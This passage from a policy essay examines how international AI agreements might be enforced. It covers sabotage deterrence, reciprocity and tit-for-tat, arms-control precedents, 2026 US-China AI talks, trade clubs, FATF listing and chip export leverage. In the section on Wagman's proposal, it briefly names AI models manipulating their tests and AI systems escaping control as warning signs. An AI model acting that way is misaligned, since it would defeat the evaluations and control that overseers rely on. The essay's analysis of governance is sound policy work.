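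MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can treat states that pursue forbidden technology. These examples are not very reassuring, because sanctions did not stop North Korea, as MIRI concedes in the draft's commentary. Scher and colleagues also argue that even one superintelligence built outside the rules could be fatal. A coalition of both powers would have far more leverage over small states than any past sanctions regime, because it would control nearly the entire chip supply. Its threats would be credible mainly against states that could neither make their own chips nor retaliate.

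### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage if a state seeks dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can strike first and survive.

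A rival would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Because sabotage mainly removes the violator's gain rather than adding to its losses, as sanctions do, it could deter a state that would accept almost any penalty for a decisive advantage.

The threat deters only if both sides know which projects would provoke an attack and the rival notices such a project before it succeeds. The attack also has to stay limited, or the rival will be too afraid of war to carry it out. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore suggest that governments make the steps of escalation known in advance, build data centres away from cities and give each other some view of their AI projects.

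Critics doubt that these conditions hold. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, questioned the nuclear comparison in a 2025 commentary. A nuclear attack is easy to recognise, but progress towards superintelligence has no clear threshold. Developers can also spread their work over many sites, so an attacker could not be confident of stopping it. An attack on a great power's territory could also lead to a wider war.

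David Abecassis of MIRI, who co-wrote the draft treaty, is more sympathetic to the aim but objects that the proposed trigger comes too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about AI systems reaching the point where they improve themselves with little human help. By then a rival might have very little time to notice and respond. Abecassis wants earlier red lines that outsiders can check. In practice this would bring MAIM close to a verified agreement.

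Hendrycks and other defenders reply that deterrence does not require certainty, because a state that thinks its project might not survive an attack already has a reason to hold back. They also argue that such a project would need large data centres and many employees, so spies could infiltrate it. They add that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a theory about it. This last point is a persuasive reason to expect sabotage, but sabotage might not keep the peace, because a state that expects an attack may hide its project or hurry to finish it.

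### Threatening a nuclear-armed power

A threat is credible if the state making it would prefer to carry it out when the time came. Suppose a rival's success would do a government 100 units of harm, and sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. Sabotage would then prevent 50 units of harm on average. If a nuclear war would do 1,000 units of harm, the government should sabotage the project only if it thinks the chance of causing a war is below 5 per cent. If sabotage would only delay the project and prevent a tenth as much harm, the limit falls to 0.5 per cent.

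If the government instead believes that losing the race would be as bad as nuclear war, sabotage would be worth 500, and the government might accept almost a 50 per cent risk of escalation. Credibility therefore depends less on weapons than on what leaders believe about superintelligence and what their rivals think they believe. A government that considers the danger exaggerated may dismiss a serious threat from a rival that considers it existential.

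History gives some support to both readings. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 and decided against it. Iran and Syria, which suffered air strikes, had no nuclear weapons. But nuclear weapons don't prevent every attack. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged strategic bombers deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, so the attack was a smaller escalation than a peacetime strike on a Chinese or American data centre would be.

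Covert sabotage is the most credible threat in either plan, because the attacker can deny it and the victim can choose to overlook it. It is also the least certain to work. Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme without ending it, and a developer that has saved copies of its model can restart a damaged training run. Bombing a data centre would do more lasting harm, which also makes it harder to believe that one great power would do it to another. Neither power could rely on such a threat to hold the other to a strict limit for decades, but it might deter a government that had already frightened everyone else from openly rushing to build superintelligence.

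## Reciprocity between rivals

The simplest way to punish a state for breaking an agreement is to stop keeping it too. If the United States limits its training runs only as long as China does the same, a Chinese breach ends the American limit, and China loses whatever that limit was worth to it. No third country has to help. Ending the limit also frees the United States from a restriction, so this threat is easier to believe than a threat to impose sanctions, which would reduce its own trade, or to launch an air strike on a nuclear power.

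Under reciprocity, the violator's loss, *S*, equals the value the violator places on its rival's restraint. A state that gains little from that restraint therefore has little to lose by cheating.

### The right to suspend a treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes reciprocity a legal right. If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. A breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A secret training run above an agreed limit would be a material breach, but a late report normally would not.

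When one state breaches a treaty that has more than two parties, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either entirely or only towards the violator. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty towards the violator on its own. Article 60 also lets any innocent party suspend its own obligations if the treaty is one where a breach by one state radically changes every other party's position. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example, and a treaty that sets a ceiling on AI training would probably qualify too.

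Except in urgent cases, a state must give three months' notice before it acts, and the accused state can object. Since the accused can usually refuse to go to court, the accuser in practice decides whether there was a breach. The article also makes an exception for rules in humanitarian treaties that protect people, so an army may not kill its prisoners even if the enemy has killed prisoners.

### Tit-for-tat and mistakes

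Around 1980 Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Anatol Rapoport's tit-for-tat, which copies its opponent's last move, was the simplest of the 14 entries and scored highest. It won again in a second tournament with 62 entries, even though the entrants knew the first result. Axelrod thought it won because it never cheats first, retaliates at once, resumes cooperating as soon as its opponent does, and is easy for an opponent to understand.

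Unlike the programs, governments can't see each other's moves perfectly. In the following sequence, two states play tit-for-tat and neither wants to cheat.

| Round | State A | State B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restrains | Restrains | B misreads an electricity meter and concludes that A raced |
| 2 | Restrains | Races | B retaliates |
| 3 | Races | Restrains | A retaliates, while B copies A's restraint in round 2 |
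| 4 | Restrains | Races | B retaliates again |
| 5 | Races | Restrains | A retaliates again |

With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, each state now averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the feud or leave both states racing. If mistakes keep happening, even rarely, the long-run average falls to 2.25.

Forgiveness can stop the retaliation. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) studied a generous version of tit for tat that sometimes overlooks a breach. With these payoffs, it does so one time in three. After a mistaken retaliation, two more follow on average, and the chance that the feud survives six opportunities to forgive is about 9 per cent. Forgiving more often would encourage cheating. A state that cheats once gains 2, and it loses 3 if its rival retaliates in the next round. When the rival retaliates two times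 in three, the expected loss is also 2, but with a more forgiving rival it would be smaller than the gain.

It is better to correct a mistake before anyone retaliates. The United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission for this purpose in 1972, after their first agreements on strategic weapons. When American intelligence spotted what looked like forbidden new missile silos, the Soviet side explained in the commission that they were launch-control centres, and later evidence supported this. The commission worked less well when one side was lying. The United States complained in 1983 about a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet Union did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated their treaty on missile defence.

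### Reciprocity in war

The political scientist James Morrow tested reciprocity in war, where the incentive to break rules is strongest. His paper *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) covers wars between states from 1900 to the 1991 Gulf War. For each pair of enemies, Morrow graded both sides' conduct on subjects such as prisoners of war, chemical weapons, the bombing of cities and the treatment of civilians. The four grades ran from full compliance to none and reflected how frequent and serious the violations were. Morrow then examined whether each side's compliance followed its enemy's.

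The two sides' conduct did match, and it matched more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification by one side alone made little difference, except that democracies complied more with treaties they had ratified. Joint ratification plausibly matters because both sides then know in advance which acts will bring a response. Reciprocity worked better for chemical weapons, which leaders control, than for the treatment of civilians, where individual soldiers can break a rule against orders.

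The study can't prove that the treaties caused the difference, since states that ratify the same treaty may already have more in common. Matching conduct can also be bad, as when both armies kill prisoners. Even so, the contrast between subjects is useful for AI. A training run on 100,000 chips requires decisions by a company's leaders and often a government's knowledge. A small research project is more like the conduct of individual soldiers, so a state might retaliate for a project its rival never ordered.

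### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Each inspected the other's sites until the agreed inspection period ended in 2001, and then relied on its own intelligence.

The United States says Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. It raised the matter privately with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it in July 2014. Russia denied the accusation and asked for proof, but the United States withheld details to protect its sources and did not publicly name the missile until late 2017. Russia in turn complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's consultation body met in 2016 and 2017 but did not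 resolve the disputes.

The United States meanwhile started research on a similar missile, as the treaty allowed, to show Russia what it stood to lose. In December 2018 the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Russia displayed its missile's launch canister in January and said the missile had a range of 480 kilometres, but observers could not determine the range from the canister. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

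The United States withdrew roughly ten years after the first suspected tests, so the response was very late. Russia also probably did not fear it. President Putin had complained since 2007 that Russia's neighbours could build these missiles while Russia could not, and American officials had similar worries about China, which had never joined. Both governments had started to see advantages in being free of the treaty, so the American penalty gave Russia an outcome it partly wanted.

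### How New START wore away

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited Russia and the United States each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged data twice a year. They completed 328 inspections before the pandemic halted the visits in March 2020. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors return, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States.

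Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending the New START treaty but would stay within its numerical limits. His main complaint was Western support for Ukraine, which had little to do with the treaty. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and responded in steps. In March it stopped providing the twice-yearly data. In June it also stopped providing updates on the location of its missiles and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, but promised to reverse these measures if Russia returned to compliance. Both countries kept notifying each other of missile launches under an older agreement.

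In September 2025 Putin offered to respect the limits for another year after the treaty expired, provided the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Trump rejected an extension that day and called for a new, improved treaty. The following week Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. By then, neither side had a right to inspect the other.

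Reciprocity worked better here than it had under the INF Treaty. The American response was proportionate and reversible, and the dispute did not set off an immediate rush to deploy more warheads. But the two governments gave up inspections first, which made the promises they kept harder to check. An AI agreement between the United States and China could likewise break down over an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, even if both sides were keeping it.

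### Where reciprocity fits AI, and where it does not

Two countries lead in frontier AI, so each knows whose restraint it most wants and can respond to the other's conduct without anyone's permission. Limits on computing power are also easy to adjust. A state can switch off a tenth of its chips and switch them back on the same day if its rival cheats, whereas replacing a destroyed missile takes years. Other concessions are permanent. For example, if a company reveals a training method to a rival's inspectors, they will still know it after inspections end.

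Reciprocity works best when both sides would lose about equally from each other's breaches. Suppose the rival's restraint is worth 2 to the leading state and 8 to the trailing one. If others catch two out of three violations, the threat of losing that restraint deters the leading state only from violations worth less than 4, while it deters the trailing state from those worth less than 16. The trailing state might therefore ask for something extra before it signs. Violations that could bring a decisive advantage are even harder to deter, because the winner may no longer care about its rival's restraint.

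Retaliation is hard to aim at the violator alone when many states take part. In the example of ten states and one safety measure, a state gains 10.5 by skipping the measure while the others take it. If one other state skips it in response, the violator loses 9.5 of that gain, but the eight innocent states together lose 76. A second state would have to retaliate to make the violation unprofitable, and that would harm the bystanders even more.

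The harm to outsiders is the best reason not to make every rule reciprocal. If China released a model without safeguards against the design of biological weapons, releasing an unsafe American model in response would only add to the danger. States could treat such safeguards like the protection of prisoners of war, which a state must uphold even if its enemy does not. They could then make only limits on computing power or exchanges of data conditional on the other side's conduct.

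### Restraint in small steps

Rivals sometimes exchange restraint without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from overseas bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures eight days later, and the two countries took thousands of warheads out of service. They did not agree to any inspections, and American officials later doubted that Russia had kept all its promises.

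An exchange over AI would probably need more checking. The following sequence assumes, for illustration, that the United States uses the equivalent of 4 million H100 chips for frontier training and China uses 1 million. Each stage except the last lasts 30 days.

| Stage | What both states do | What each checks before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare all data centres above 10 megawatts | Whether satellite images and other intelligence match the list |
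| 2 | Open five declared sites of the other side's choice | Whether the chips on site match the declaration |
| 3 | Switch off 10 per cent of their training chips | Whether cameras and power meters show that those chips stayed idle |
| 4 | Switch off another 10 per cent | The same, plus whether reruns of training samples match the declared work |
| 5 | Keep every training run below 10²⁷ FLOP for a year | Whether the year's computing accounts balance, before both renew the limit |

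Small stages limit what a cheater can gain. If China secretly ran the 100,000 chips it had promised to switch off in stage 3, it could perform about 10²⁶ operations in 30 days, a tenth of the limit for a single run. If both states had promised to switch off all their training chips at once, China could have performed about 10²⁷ operations by cheating in the same way. The United States could cheat with 400,000 chips in stage 3 and perform four times as many operations as China. China could ask for checks on American sites every seven or eight days to make the two risks equal.

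Suppose the meters show that some of China's chips drew power during stage 3. Both states stay at that stage while China explains. If a technician finds a broken meter, they replace it and continue. If samples of the work show a hidden training run, the United States can switch its 400,000 chips back on. But it should keep the declarations and site visits going, because it needs them to see what China does next. Russia and the United States did the opposite when they gave up inspections and kept the limits.

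A sequence of reciprocal steps is weakest at its last stage. Suppose that in each of five stages, a state loses 6 by taking its own step and gains 10 from its rival's matching step. A state that cheats in the first stage avoids losing 6 but gives up four later stages worth a net 4 each, or 16 in total. If it cheats in the fifth stage, it avoids losing 6 and gives up nothing. A rival that expects this has a reason to cheat in the fourth stage, and cooperation can break down stage by stage, back to the first. The sequence therefore needs to lead to something that both states want to keep, such as a limit they can renew every year.

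### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments have held talks but have not publicly committed to even the first stage of such a sequence. They agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold a new round of discussions about AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Officials then discussed AI during trade consultations in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

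After the state visit, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except for the terminology and the date of the next meeting. The White House said both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", while the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American term. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

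Accounts of the Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November differed in substance. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's fuller Chinese-language report adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on super intelligence. Neither report mentions military decisions. That part of the account comes from a television interview Bessent gave the next day.

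| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue (September) | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Human control (Shenzhen) | Bessent: humans involved in military decisions | Xi: AI always under human control, with no mention of military use |

Bessent's wording leaves the scope open. In the interview quoted by AsiaOne, he says humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but he limits the ban on autonomy to "major military actions". The first phrase could apply to a single drone, while the second could leave out most battlefield uses. It is also unclear what counts as involvement, which could mean as little as an officer approving a machine's targets within seconds. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans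 in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The military understanding appears to have no published text. In November 2024, by contrast, the American and Chinese accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi both said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text or a way to check the other's command systems, neither government could readily establish a breach and respond to it.

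The incident channel may be more useful, because it could correct a mistaken accusation before either side acts on it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. But Berkowitz reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. A government may also hesitate to report an accident that reveals how advanced its systems are.

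The planned dialogue was supposed to settle some of this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, suggested three subjects for November: defining what counts as a major risk, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing more countries into the discussion. It also proposed consequences for a government that fails to report. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American expectations that Bessent gave on 10 November included exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, although Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails.

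It is unclear whether the November meeting took place. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that it had. On 8 October, a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, for a date, and she referred the question to the responsible department. On 24 November, Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still said the meeting was due that month, in a caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have held part of the discussion there.

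Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (Global Governance Media, 2026) lists "super intelligence" among the summit's themes, but AsiaOne describes tariff cuts and the trade truce as the main unfinished business between the two countries. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open after the leaders met in Shenzhen. Neither government has publicly offered to limit its AI development in return for a limit on the other's.

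### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that such an exchange doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. Wagman is a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and formerly headed Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. In Wagman's view, the two governments don't need to agree on privacy, censorship or military AI, because neither benefits from AI systems that escape control or help someone cause a biological disaster. Wagman says they should agree in advance on warning signs and on which development steps to slow or stop if those signs appear.

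The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that complying is the better choice.

This is right about trust in a rival's intentions. Tit-for-tat won its tournaments without such trust, and the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals while each assumed the other might cheat. Agreeing on warning signs beforehand would also reduce mistaken accusations, and it resembles the first item on Yuyuan Tantian's list. The governments would still have to trust the evidence, though. Outsiders might notice a large new data centre, but they would learn that a model had manipulated its tests only if the developer told them or let inspectors in.

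The plan also has to specify which country slows down when warning signs appear. The leading country will probably see them first. If only that country has to slow down, its rival catches up, so the leader has a strong incentive to hide the signs. If both have to slow down when either reports a sign, the leader can report it without losing its lead, but the other country has to accept a limit before its own systems have become dangerous. Requiring both to slow down fits reciprocity better, though the leader could abuse the rule by raising false alarms to hold its rival back.

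Shared fear of a catastrophe may not be enough to bring either government to this point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a disaster but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Wagman's condition that a government lose enough by cheating is therefore the hardest to meet. If a government expects to gain more from winning than from its rival's restraint, the threat of losing that restraint won't deter it from cheating. Other states would have to threaten something else it values, such as its trade or its supply of chips.

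## Trade and chip access as enforcement

A club is a group of states that gives its members benefits it denies to outsiders. Members trade freely with each other and charge or exclude everyone else, so a state that wants the benefits has to join and keep the rules. Each member decides only what may cross its own border, as every government already does, so the club does not rule outsiders. A violator loses trade as well as its rival's restraint, so a club can raise the violator's loss, *S*, above the value of that restraint.

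### How a tariff enlarges a coalition

In the earlier ten-state example, only four states joined the coalition, because staying out saved each of the others 2.5. Suppose each member now charges a tariff that costs every outsider 0.6. With four members, an outsider loses 2.4, slightly less than it saves, so it stays out. With five, it loses 3 and prefers to join. Each new member raises the penalty for the rest, until all ten belong and nobody pays the tariff. The states' combined payoff is then 65, compared with 26 for the coalition of four without a tariff.

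Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, modelled this idea for climate change, with 15 regions that each pursue their own economic interest. Club members must price carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed level and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0 to 10 per cent.

In Nordhaus's model, no region joins without a tariff. When he started the model with the countries that had accepted binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, that coalition fell apart too. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of only 2 per cent brings in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent achieves more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10 per cent tariff.

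The following figures, in billions of dollars a year, show the choice facing the United States at a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent, if all other rich countries have joined.

| | Joins | Stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 |
| Effect of the tariff | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 |

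The tariff turns a loss of $8.2 billion from joining into a gain of $44.1 billion. Much of that gain comes from charging countries that haven't joined, so it shrinks as more of them do. But the United States would be $7.4 billion better off as a member even if it earned nothing from the tariff.

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, because a climate treaty would change trade law to forbid it. This assumption requires some of the missing authority, since someone would have to make outsiders obey that law. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, drop the assumption and let outsiders impose retaliatory tariffs. In their model, every country still joins the club, but the carbon price it can require depends on which countries found it. If the European Union and the United States start it, the highest carbon price that every country will accept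 is $53, which cuts global emissions by 18.6 per cent. If China is also a founder, the price can rise to $89 and the cut to 28 per cent, about two-thirds of the ideal reduction.

Both models imply that a club can more easily enforce modest rules than strict ones. Members give up more under a stricter rule, while the penalty for staying out remains the same. Trade penalties might therefore persuade a government to require safety tests but not to stop frontier training.

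Tariffs would also strain the trading system, and Nordhaus warns that a club should use them only if its benefits justify that danger. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) says that climate clubs raise unsettled questions of World Trade Organization (WTO) law, but predicts that a WTO panel would uphold the design it proposes.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known environmental treaty that used trade in this way. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. In 1993 they also stopped importing non-members' refrigerators, air conditioners and certain other products that contained CFCs. Members could exempt a non-member that kept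 to the limits, so a country could avoid the trade bans without joining.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules stopped companies from moving a CFC factory to a non-member and selling its output back to members. Each country that joined also shrank the market left to non-members. South Korea, which exported household appliances and cars, joined in 1992.

The treaty also gave poorer countries ten extra years to meet the first limits, but China and India still refused to join without money for switching to other chemicals. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund to cover the additional cost. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its board, and a decision needs a majority in each group. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, and by 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty.

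The protocol's members also faced a breach by a major power. In 1995 Russia said it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production. The other members restricted its CFC exports and made financial help conditional on progress. Donors then paid to close its CFC factories, and production stopped in 2000.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement may lack. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and they soon developed substitutes. The United States expected the benefits to its own citizens, mainly fewer skin cancers, to be many times the cost. The trade rules therefore did not have to force the strongest country to join.

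### CFC-11 and eastern China

By 2010, members reported producing almost no CFC-11, one of the main gases the treaty covers. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not account for the whole increase, so someone was probably making the gas again.

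Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to attribute at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase in emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

China stepped up inspections and closed illegal production sites, although it reported finding far less of the gas than the measurements implied. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to roughly their pre-2013 level, and global emissions had fallen sharply. The other members had not imposed trade penalties on China. The Chinese government had little reason to protect small foam makers that were breaking its own law, so exposure and diplomatic pressure were probably enough.

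A state that had ordered a secret AI training run would be harder to embarrass into stopping. It would also be harder to catch, because a training run leaves no trace comparable to CFC-11, which spreads through the whole atmosphere, where any country can measure it. Even with that trace to measure, scientists published their evidence about five years after the illegal emissions began.

### The Financial Action Task Force

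The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, it has only 65 people. Its recommendations are not a treaty and are not binding.

Enforcement begins with peer review, in which experts from other countries assess a government's laws and whether they work in practice. FATF then meets three times a year to decide which countries belong on its two public lists. Countries on the grey list have promised to fix serious weaknesses under closer monitoring, while those on the black list have failed to act and aren't cooperating. At a meeting in mid-2026, FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina to the grey list and removed Namibia and Algeria, according to the US Treasury. Iran stayed on the black list, which exposes it to countermeasures by other states.

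When FATF grey-lists a country, banks abroad do much of the enforcing, even though FATF doesn't tell anyone to stop doing business there. These banks fear fines and the cost of extra checks, so they may delay payments, reduce credit or end their relationships with the country's banks. Political scientist Julia Morse calls this market enforcement.

Economists disagree about how much grey-listing hurts. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, the first estimate means a loss of $1.9 billion in a quarter and the second $325 million to $650 million.

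The estimates differ partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, while banks often react earlier, during the review. Some of the older studies that Kida and Paetzold discuss found little or no effect. One of them, based on records of international payments, found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments, with no consistent change in the number they sent.

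The penalty also outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the grey list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships. This weakens the incentive to comply, since a government cannot expect full relief when it fixes the problem. Listed governments have usually tightened their laws, but this doesn't prove that money laundering has fallen. An AI club could likewise end up rewarding countries for passing laws they do not enforce.

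Many of the countries that FATF lists had little say in its standards. Its members are mostly richer countries, and most poorer ones take part through regional bodies, according to *The participation of low and middle-income countries* by U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption research centre. U4 adds that the regional bodies' influence is hard to judge because many meetings are closed and FATF does not usually publish detailed reports of its plenaries.

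Between 2010 and 2020 FATF listed 65 jurisdictions, none of them in the G7, according to Financial Mail's *The hypocrisy behind greylisting* (2023). After FATF added Kenya and Namibia to the grey list in early 2024, 12 of its 21 entries were in sub-Saharan Africa. RUSI's *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing* argues that FATF should concentrate on countries that matter to the financial system instead of punishing poor ones that pose little threat to it. The countries that wrote the standards have rarely been at risk of listing, though the pattern doesn't prove bias, because poor countries often have weaker regulators.

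### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed applying this method to AI, calling it jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organization would agree on minimum standards and certify countries, rather than companies, based on whether they had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

National regulators would still inspect their own companies, so foreign inspectors would not need access to trade secrets. A country without the necessary experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues suggest, as an example of the standards, that countries require licences for models above about 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train large models, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

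The organisation itself would have no power to punish, but its members would pass laws against importing products whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and against exporting chips or other AI inputs to those countries. Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its airlines. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's supervision falls below the UN agency's standards, it can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the European Union have related rules.

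In a stronger version of the plan, a country could obtain a certificate only if it passed these trade bans itself. A member that went on selling chips to a violator could lose its own certificate. This addresses the temptation to leave the punishing to others, because enforcement would go ahead unless members acted together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues accept that the stronger version would be harder to launch. If an important market left, other members might also drop their bans, and the arrangement could collapse.

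The import ban would be difficult to apply. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. A customs officer can find CFCs in a refrigerator, but can't tell from inspecting a car whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design it.

Models can also cross borders without passing through customs. Anyone can download Alibaba's Qwen models, which passed three billion downloads in six months, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). A ban on chip exports would be easier to enforce than a ban on model exports, because chips are physical goods made in a few factories.

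Certification works better against careless companies than against a government that intends to cheat. A state could pass every required law, earn its certificate and still run a forbidden project in secret. The plan also leaves out military AI, where Trager and colleagues expect slower progress.

### Why chips give leverage

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow, which would help inspectors count new chips and also lets governments withhold them. TSMC in Taiwan prints the circuits of nearly all these chips with lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked to feed data to the processor quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of the chips.

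A few governments could cut off almost any other country from new frontier chips. The United States can do much of this alone, because it claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology.

An embargo acts slowly, however, because it stops new deliveries but leaves existing chips running. A state that already had enough chips could still finish a forbidden training run, though it would fall behind later. If its rivals doubled their computing power every year while its own stayed constant, its capacity relative to theirs would fall to an eighth of its starting level in three years. The threat of an embargo is therefore better at deterring a long race than a single violation that could bring a decisive advantage.

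The leverage may also fade as China builds its own chip supply. Chinese companies already make AI chips with older lithography machines. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 Bessent said Nvidia's H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, but that Chinese customers had ordered few while the country developed its own. Bessent thought China was "probably many years behind", though he had an interest in presenting the controls as effective. But the weak demand he described shows that China is willing to accept worse chips for now to reduce its dependence on foreign ones.

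Suppose a state would lose 50 units of value if it were cut off from imported chips today, and growing domestic production reduces that loss by a fifth every year. If other states catch two out of three violations, and a caught violator gains nothing from the violation, the threat of a cutoff now deters any violation worth less than 100. After five years it would deter only those worth less than about 33. Governments that want to use chip access to support an agreement therefore have a reason to negotiate early. Each new restriction also gives the target another reason to build its own chip factories.

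### American controls and Pax Silica

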